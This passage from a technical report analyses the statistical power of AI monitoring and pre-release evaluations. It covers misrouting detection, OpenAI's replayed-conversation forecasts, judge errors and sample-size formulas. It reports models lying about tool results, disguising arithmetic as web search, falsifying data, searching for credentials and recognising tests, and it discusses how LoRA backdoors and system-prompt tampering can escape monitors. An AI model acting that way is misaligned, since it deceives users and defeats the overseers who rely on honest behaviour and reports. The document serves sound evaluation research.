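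- Log probability tracking flags a change only if the average log probability moves by more than 1.0. At a share of 16%, the wrong servers' log probabilities would have to differ by at least 6.25, which means that the token probabilities differ by a factor of about 500. At 0.8%, a typical window of 24 requests contains no misrouted request at all.
- For nearly tied tokens, the live rule requires the average distance between the new and the reference token frequencies to exceed 0.5. With three samples from an exact tie, chance alone gives an average of 0.25. Misrouting 16% of requests raises this to at most about 0.34, even if the wrong servers always return a token never seen before.
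- The Stability Monitor's squared signal falls to a 39th of that of a complete switch at 16%, and to less than a 15,000th at 0.8%.

The live rules are strict because their designers wanted few false alarms. Looser rules would help somewhat at 16% but would not remove the dilution.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the dilution by counting unusual answers. Its test is for an auditor who can run the advertised model and suspects that the provider sends part of the traffic to a cheaper one. The test scores how improbable each answer is under the advertised model, adjusts one temperature setting to fit the whole batch, and counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. The threshold must also allow for providers' legitimate choices, such as penalties on repetition.

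The researchers mixed real answers from substitute models into those of two advertised models. With 200 requests and a 10% share of substitutes, the counting test had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings. In the settings with short answers, the Hamming and rank tests had no power against the main substitutes when they had to allow for the same legitimate choices as the counting test. When the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the counting test's power on long answers never exceeded 7%, even at a 25% share.

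If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, this test would probably miss the fault however many requests the auditor sent. Its thresholds lie between five and eight odd answers in 200, which implies that some legitimate configurations produce odd answers at a rate of roughly 1% to 2%. The misrouting would add at most 0.8 percentage points, so if the endpoint otherwise produces almost no odd answers, the total stays within the rate the test must allow (own calculation). The betting test has the same limitation because of its tolerance.

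### What a silent monitor means

If a monitor detects no change, either the model has not changed or the test has too little power. If an endpoint has a 7% chance of changing in a given month, about the rate of suspected changes in the log probability study, a negative result from a test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate lowers the chance that it has changed to 1.6%. With 6% power, which the Hamming test would have had in the worst hour of the routing error, the chance falls only to 6.9% (own calculation). A negative result from the weaker test is therefore almost no evidence that the endpoint is unchanged, and the same applies to the endpoints that passed the audit of 31 commercial services.

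A test's power depends on the change it has to detect, and outsiders seldom learn which changes took place. Provider metadata seems to help little. OpenAI's older interface returns a code called `system_fingerprint` with each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by repeating the same request to six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a name's answers. This was true even of dated versions, which users expect to stay fixed.

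OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code means, so a new code doesn't show that the model's behaviour has changed. One dated version of GPT-4o returned 129 codes in spring 2026, although log probability tracking had found no change in it between June and December 2025. The data can't distinguish between three possible explanations: the differences between configurations don't affect the outputs, the test was too weak to detect them, or the service became less stable between the two studies.

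An operator can at least measure a monitor's power against known changes, as Leshin and colleagues did on their own server. To simulate a partial fault, the operator could mix in answers from another model, as in the substitution experiments, but this measures the monitor's power only against that substitute.

### Sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to danger

Log probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation. Such a step slightly changes nearly all the weights, and therefore the probabilities after almost any prompt, including "x". The test detects this side effect without sampling the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to change. It could detect a model that had learned to sabotage code as easily as one that had learned to write better recipes, but it could not tell them apart.

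Every new release changes the weights, so the test would always report a difference. It is more useful between releases, when the weights should stay the same. An unexpected alarm could then reveal tampering, and the developer could investigate with more resource-intensive tests.

Even for tampering, the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its danger. Chauvin and colleagues found that their method was much worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. After one training step on a small Qwen model, the LoRA version was about 3,000 times closer to the original than the fully fine-tuned version. A backdoor added with LoRA might therefore be harder to detect than a short, harmless round of full fine-tuning (own inference).

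Some dangerous changes leave the weights untouched. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the Grok chatbot with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A monitor that queries the model through the API, without the product's system prompt, would measure the same log probabilities before and after such a change.

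## Observation: forecasting a new model's behaviour from replayed conversations

Monitoring a live service can detect a change in a model's behaviour only after the change has reached users. OpenAI tries to measure changes before release with a method called Deployment Simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to conversations that users had with its predecessor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

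### The procedure

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Remove the current model's answer and let the candidate model write a new one.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, write instructions for a grader, which is a language model acting as a judge. The share of new answers that it flags is the forecast.
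5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

Each conversation contributes one new answer, so the sample covers many different prompts. This avoids the main weakness of a fixed prompt set, although the sample will still miss any trigger that no earlier user typed. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve the estimates.

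The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from the "Thinking" version of GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues used only conversations whose users allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data, and left out business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files. The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others concern misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool returned.

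The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore blind, but the team finished them after the release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How close the forecasts came

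This table gives flagged answers per 100,000 for seven of the 20 categories:

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
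| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. Its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Across all the models, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.47, only slightly better than the 1.53 from assuming that every rate would stay where it was with GPT-5.2 (own calculation). Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some categories are over 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change (own calculation).

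The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this assumption on average across categories, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The best-known result is that the simulation predicted the direction of change more accurately than "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). These cases are all disallowed content, because the Challenging Prompts don't cover other categories. Across all categories with changes of that size, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

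Three things weaken the comparison:

- The entire gap between 12 and 7 comes from two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. The Challenging Prompts never produced extremist content from any of the models, and the researchers counted each of the three resulting ties as a wrong prediction.
- The simulation's own predictions for extremism rested on tiny counts. The published rates imply that each came from a difference of about one flagged answer, such as two instead of one in 200,000 (own calculation).
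- Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times.

All these numbers come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check them because the conversations are private. The researchers did disclose two mistakes that, once corrected, made their method look worse. In one, they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

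### What the graders can hide

The same graders label the simulated and real answers, so their mistakes largely cancel when researchers compare the two. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, this adds 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the measured rate, so the forecast looks accurate whether or not the model misbehaves.

In half of the 20 categories, GPT-5.4's measured rate was below 20 per 100,000. If the graders wrongly flagged one in 10,000 answers, those errors would account for at least half of the flags in these categories (own calculation). OpenAI had validated the graders for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, but at these rates validation is useful only if it shows that the graders almost never flag a harmless answer. The study's forecasts test how well the simulation reproduces the graders' output after release, but they cannot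 test whether the graders are right.

For misaligned actions, the graders also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They need it for categories such as fabricated facts, where they have to find signs that the model knew its statement was untrue. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning, the measured rate can fall even if the behaviour stays the same.

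### Where the floor of one in 200,000 comes from

OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Each earlier model supplied about 200,000 conversations, so a behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in a simulation, and about 37% of simulations would not contain it.

The floor is therefore a limit on seeing a behaviour, and a generous one. Detecting a change takes more, as these rates for a simulation of 200,000 answers show (own calculations, assuming perfect graders and, for the last two rows, as many answers from the old model):

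| Goal | Rate needed in the new model |
|---|---|
| One occurrence on average | 1 in 200,000 |
| A 95% chance of at least one occurrence | 1 in 67,000 |
| 80% power to detect a change, if the old model never shows the behaviour | 1 in 30,000 |
| 80% power to detect a change, if the old rate is 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 21,000 |

A behaviour already at the stated floor would therefore have to become about nine times as common before the developer could reliably detect the increase.

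Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest choosing conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely and correcting for that choice afterwards, as importance sampling does. This would not help with failures that are possible only because of the model's new features if old conversations don't trigger them.

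### Calculator hacking

The graders can count only behaviours that someone has already described. GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI was not tracking at the time. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web, which OpenAI later called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and report that the audit would have found the behaviour before release.

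The open-ended audit finds the behaviour, and a grader can then measure how often it occurs. If the audit examines answers individually, ordinary answers don't dilute the changed ones as they do in a comparison of mean embeddings. At GPT-5.4's rate of 35 per 100,000, the mean-distance test in the earlier worked example would need about 1.8 million answers from each model (own calculation).

But the audit has to identify an answer as wrong. Calculator hacking was an easy case in one respect, because its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The researchers also knew about it when they ran the audit. They call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, which seems right for a single common behaviour.

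The audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. To derive an upper limit on the rate of any new type, the researchers assumed that the audit always detects a type that occurs at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new types. A type then needs about 20 expected occurrences for a 99.5% chance of reaching ten, or a rate of about 1 in 35,000. For a simulation of 200,000 answers, the same rule gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 (own calculation), which is 20 times the stated floor. Neither limit holds if the audit misses a type that occurs ten times.

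Even after OpenAI had named the behaviour, it forecast the rate badly. The simulation suggested that calculator hacking would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common as in GPT-5.2. OpenAI attributes this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service.

### Old conversations and simulated tools

A forecast can fail because the simulated service differs from the real one, or because users behave differently after release. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations in the simulation. They compared these answers with its real ones to measure the effect of the simulated service, and with its simulated answers to GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of using older conversations. The simulated service caused the largest errors, and without that problem the largest error would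 have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference between the simulation's software and the software serving real users, which they say they have since fixed.

Older conversations may matter more when a new model can do new things. Rates also drift within one model's deployment. In many categories, they varied more there than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings. A developer who compares last month's real answers with the new model's could mistake this drift for a change in the model. Giving both models the same conversations avoids this, and should also cancel any simulation error that affects both equally (own inference).

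Tools are harder to simulate. An agent writing code may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other services. Letting an untested model make these calls on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 answering in place of GPT-5.4.

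To measure realism, a third model saw the real and the simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had four kinds of help:

- the original conversation
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of past tool responses
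- read-only access to network services

The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so another judge might find differences that this one missed (own inference). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a share of 42.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and the later model GPT-6 Astra writing the answers.

### When the model recognises a test

A larger sample can't correct a measured rate if the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 answers when it takes a conversation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the measured rate is 1 in 100,000, and running more tests only gives a more precise estimate of that wrong rate. Test recognition can also distort comparisons between models. If the old model recognises half of the tests and the new one 90%, the measured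 rate falls fivefold even though behaviour towards users hasn't changed (own calculation).

OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acts, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warns that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted results like these.

Replayed conversations look much more like real use than ordinary tests do. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in the three ways shown in the table. For the first row, a separate copy of the model judged whether a transcript came from a test. For the other two, a monitor searched the chain of thought for statements about being in an alignment test, or for any reasoning about oversight.

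| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The first row shows that the model can recognise ordinary tests when asked. Unprompted, it may not consider whether it is being tested, or act on that. The ordinary tests often had obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

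The advantage was smaller in agentic tasks with newer models. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. The monitor flagged 34 serious misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons (own calculation, assuming independent tasks).

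Test recognition probably doesn't explain the gap. If each model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and recognition was unrelated to how tempting the task was, Astra's higher rate of recognition would lower its count by only about 7% relative to Sol's (own calculation). When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. But this doesn't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down. OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's. For this difference in reasoning alone to explain the gap, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious actions less than half as often as Sol's (own calculation). Although Astra had fewer flags overall, it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

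Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into the same problem in a purpose-built test. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour provide little evidence of how well aligned Astra is.

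### A version with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of the conversations and had recent OpenAI models write new final answers.

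Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but still informative. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private conversations. WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore use it to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to reliably detect a doubling between two versions. The WildChat sample is also smaller, which raises the lowest nonzero rate it can measure to 0.001%, or one flagged answer in 100,000.

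GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat answers at about the same rate as in real use. Sheahan and Carroll conclude that old conversations can bring out a fault specific to a new model. However, the six categories most connected with agentic work, including calculator hacking, had forecast errors about 37 times as large as the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they give a model few chances to do long tasks with tools.

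Outsiders usually can't read the chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average WildChat error for misaligned actions rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found that errors for concealed uncertainty became about three times as large.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts each, using GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. They suggest that ordinary failings, such as made-up facts, may drive both rankings. The sample size fits that explanation, because a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear about once per model and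 could hardly affect the WildChat ranking (own inference).

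## How many samples a pre-release comparison needs

A developer who replays old conversations through a new model has to decide how many answers to collect. For a named behaviour, a short formula gives the sample size, starting from two rates: p₀, the share of the old model's answers that the judge flags, and p₁, the smallest share above p₀ worth detecting. The required sample is larger if the judge makes errors, the list of behaviours is long or prompts are repeated.

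### Comparing two rates

If the judge flags each answer with probability p, the flagged share of n independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/n. The variances of the two models' shares add up. As with the mean vectors, the threshold lies zα standard deviations above zero, and the true difference must lie another zβ above it. Solving for n, the number of outputs from each model, gives

n = (zα + zβ)² [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/(p₁ − p₀)²

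At a one-sided 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the first factor is (1.645 + 0.842)², or 6.18. The next table applies the formula to doublings (own calculation):

| Old rate | New rate | Outputs from each model | Expected flags, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 1,800 | 18 and 36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 18,500 | 19 and 37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 185,000 | 19 and 37 |
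| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 1.85 million | 19 and 37 |

Detecting a doubling always takes about 19 flagged outputs from the old model and 37 from the new one, so a behaviour half as common needs twice as many outputs. Larger rises need far fewer. Detecting a tripling from 1 in 1,000 takes about 6,200 outputs from each model, a third of what a doubling takes.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model, which agrees with the formula. A two-sided test, which looks for both rises and falls, needs 4,670. The formula is less accurate when the expected counts are very small. For a behaviour that the old model never shows, it gives 6,200 outputs at ε = 0.001, while the exact count in the earlier four-way comparison was 6,700.

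### When the behaviour never appears

If n answers contain no case of the behaviour, the true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is easier to judge as a number of events in use (own calculation):

| Clean answers | 95% upper bound | Events in a million uses | Events in a billion uses |
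|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | up to 3,000 | up to 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | up to 300 | up to 300,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | up to 15 | up to 15,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | up to 3 | up to 3,000 |

To bring the bound down to one event in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean answers.

Bounding one model's failure rate takes fewer samples than comparing two models' rates. By Kaur's calculation, a run with no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, puts a model's failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but the same set has only 22.6% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

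A clean run is weak evidence about rarer behaviour. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, an AdvBench run is still clean 59.4% of the time. If an evaluator initially thinks rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely, a clean run lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44% (own calculation from Kaur's likelihood ratio of 0.77).

### Errors by the judge

Social media companies have the same measurement problem with rare violations of their rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to such content. If the true rate is p, the judge catches a share r of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

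measured rate = r p + f(1 − p)

For rare behaviour, the second term dominates. If the behaviour's true rate is 1 in 1,000, a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless items produces about as many false flags as real ones.

When the developer compares two models, false flags in the two samples cancel on average, but they still add noise to the comparison. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of outputs, and 1 in 10,000 of the new model's outputs shows a behaviour that the old model never shows. The flagged share rises from 1% to about 1.01%, and detecting that rise takes about 12 million outputs from each model, compared with 67,000 if the judge were perfect (own calculation).

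Missed cases increase the required sample size less than false positives do. If this judge also caught only 80% of real cases, the sample would need to be about 1.6 times as large.

Rechecking the flagged answers is the cheapest remedy, because the false flags are all among them. The table shows the effect of a second check that never rejects a real case (own calculation):

| False flags removed by the second check | Outputs from each model | Answers to recheck per model |
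|---|---|---|
| None | 12 million | – |
| 90% | 1.3 million | 13,000 |
| 99% | 185,000 | 1,900 |
| All | 67,000 | 680 |

Estimating the judge's error rate and subtracting it is much less efficient. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit. It measures the judge's errors on a small human-labelled set and adjusts the test's threshold for the uncertainty in that measurement. This works in one of the paper's illustrations, which has 100 human labels and a limit of 25%. But for a judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers, 100 labels would leave an uncertainty of about one percentage point in that error rate, a hundred times the rise of 1 in 10,000 (own calculation).

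False flags also cancel out only if the judge errs equally often on both models. If the new model's style raises the false-flag rate from 1% to 1.01%, the result looks exactly like the real change, and a larger sample makes the mistake more convincing. The developer should at least use the same version of the judge for both models. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that when a vendor upgraded one of the judge models, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not got worse.

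Rohlfs and colleagues monitor the classroom products of the company MagicSchool AI. Over six months, their judges flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of those flags. The team then changed the judging in three ways:

- For most behaviours, a flag now requires the same judge to fail an answer several times in a row.
- Each behaviour has the judge model that suits it best.
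- The instructions reserve a fail for clear, serious cases.

On a benchmark of 2,482 cases, the share of flags that were real rose from 0.6% to 49%. With 21 judges per case, this means false flags fell from about 7.6% to 0.09% of verdicts (own calculation).

The new judges still caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a check. The team made those failures obvious on purpose, so they don't show how many subtle failures the judges now miss. Under some of the revised instructions, the judges ignore a fault unless it dominates the whole answer. I would not use that rule to look for sabotage, because sabotage may be one line in a long program.

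Repeated judging removes only errors that vary between runs. According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), judges based on Claude or Gemini typically change about 5% of their verdicts on a rerun. A person or a different model has a better chance of catching errors that a judge repeats on every run, such as misreading an answer in the same way each time.

### Several behaviours at once

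A developer who tests 100 behaviours at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% among the tests. Each test then has a false positive rate of 0.05%, zα rises from 1.645 to 3.29, and the required sample grows by a factor of (3.29 + 0.842)²/6.18, or about 2.8. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 then takes about 51,000 outputs from each model. Testing 1,000 behaviours raises the factor only to 3.6 (own calculation).

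The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers two corrections that are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and slightly looser thresholds to the rest, while keeping the same guarantee. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes, which suits a first screening if the developer then investigates every alarm.

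Safety studies are often too small to detect rare behaviour shifts, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tests whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse to carry them out with tools. It has about 252 samples for each model and condition, and reports a smallest detectable difference of 10 to 13 percentage points. This range seems to leave out the correction for the paper's 18 planned comparisons. For rates near 50%, the correction would raise the smallest detectable difference from 12.5 to about 17 points (own calculation).

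### Several answers to the same prompt

The formula assumes independent answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If each prompt has m answers whose flags have correlation ρ, the required number of answers is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 then requires about 68,500 answers instead of 18,500. With 100 behaviours, it requires about 190,000 (own calculations).

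The correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt depends on how the rare behaviour is spread across prompts. If every prompt triggers it once in 1,000 answers, ρ is 0, and another answer to the same prompt is as informative as an answer to a new one. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers it every time and the rest never do, ρ is 1, and ten answers to a prompt give no more information than one answer.

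Prompts can also be related to one another, for example as paraphrases or translations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) studied DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. This is equivalent to losing nearly nine-tenths of the sample (own calculation).

Ignoring such correlations causes false alarms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A one-sided test designed for a 5% false positive rate would then have a rate of 16% to 26% (own calculation). To avoid this, that paper resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. In a permutation test, the developer can likewise move all answers to a prompt together.

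*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends sampling at least three answers per prompt. It compared answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. One answer agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time, and three answers agreed 95% of the time. The recommendation makes sense for deciding how a model usually responds to a prompt, but a majority vote discards rare behaviour, because one dangerous answer in 20 doesn't change the verdict.

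For measuring a rate, one answer to each of many prompts is best. In Miller's sample-size formula, one part of the comparison's variance shrinks only with more prompts, and the other shrinks with more answers, whether to new prompts or the same ones. Spreading a fixed number of answers over new prompts is therefore never worse than repeating prompts (own inference). Repeated answers are useful when good prompts are scarce.

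### The same prompts for both models

Giving both models the same prompts cancels differences between prompts. Miller shows that this reduces the variance of the comparison by twice the covariance between the two models' average scores on each prompt. The gain is large when the same prompts are difficult for both models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate prompts, two models must differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result. Using the same prompts lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

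Rare behaviour benefits only if it is concentrated on certain prompts. The table gives the number of prompts needed to detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000, with one answer from each model to each prompt (own calculation):

| Where the behaviour occurs | Separate prompts | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often on every prompt | 18,500 | 18,500 |
| On 1% of prompts, in 10% of the old model's answers and 20% of the new model's | 18,500 | 16,100 |
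| Every time on certain prompts, with the new model keeping all the old triggers | 18,500 | 6,700 |

In the last case, the old triggers produce flags from both models, and these cancel exactly. Only the new triggers count, as if the old model had never shown the behaviour.

Shared prompts are worth using even if they don't increase power, because they ensure that a difference in the rates isn't caused by different prompts. The developer should still draw a new set for each comparison, since a fixed set would miss the same triggers every time.

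### Prompts chosen to provoke the behaviour

A comparison needs fewer samples when it uses prompts that provoke the behaviour, because the behaviour is then more common. If the rates on such prompts are 5% for the old model and 10% for the new one, 340 answers from each model are enough, compared with 18,500 from each to detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000 (own calculation). The judge's errors also matter less, because a false-flag rate of 1% is small compared with a behaviour rate of 5%.

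However, the test then measures the behaviour only on the chosen prompts, and the rate in ordinary use could stay the same or even fall. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still be close to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

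If the developer knows how the prompts were chosen, they can reweight the results to estimate the rate in ordinary use. Pinterest samples more heavily from content that a risk model scores highly, then weights each sampled item to correct for its chance of selection. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so the sample can still include violations that received low risk scores. Importance sampling applies the same correction to answers instead of prompts.

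Suppose that the riskiest 2% of prompts in a conversation log produce 90% of all cases of a behaviour. If the behaviour's overall rate is 1 in 1,000, it appears in 4.5% of answers to those prompts, and a developer would need about 380 answers from each model to detect a doubling there (own calculation). The developer would also need a separate sample from the other 98% of prompts, because a new behaviour could arise there.

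Red-teaming, in which people or programs adapt their attacks to the model's replies, can be more efficient still. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful reply to give equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeds against 90% of safe models, its failure is no evidence of safety. Evaluators therefore have to test their attacks on some models known to be safe and others known to be unsafe. They also have to count each whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages.

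### Published sample counts

The next table sets some published sample sizes against these requirements. It assumes a perfect judge, independent answers and equally many answers from both models (own calculation from the published counts):

| Evaluation | Answers or runs | 95% upper bound if all are clean | Lowest old rate whose doubling is detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical OpenAI test for scheming | 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 18 |
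| AdvBench | 520 | 1 in 174 | 1 in 30 |
| Largest of the eight suites that Kaur compares | 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 1 in 115 |
| OpenAI's largest test for scheming | about 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 330 |
| Apollo's data-falsification test of GPT-6 Astra | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 540 |
| Replayed Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Replayed WildChat conversations | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 5,400 |
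| Replayed ChatGPT conversations, per earlier model | about 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

Williams and colleagues ran OpenAI's scheming tests on GPT-5.2 in a form close to the one used for the company's system cards. Most of the 15 tests had about 300 samples, and the smallest had 160. Tests of this size can reveal a common tendency in a provocative situation, but not a behaviour that occurs at a rate near 1 in 1,000.

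Apollo's 100 runs of the older Sol were enough only because Sol falsified data often. If it had falsified data in none of those runs, its true rate could still have been 3%.

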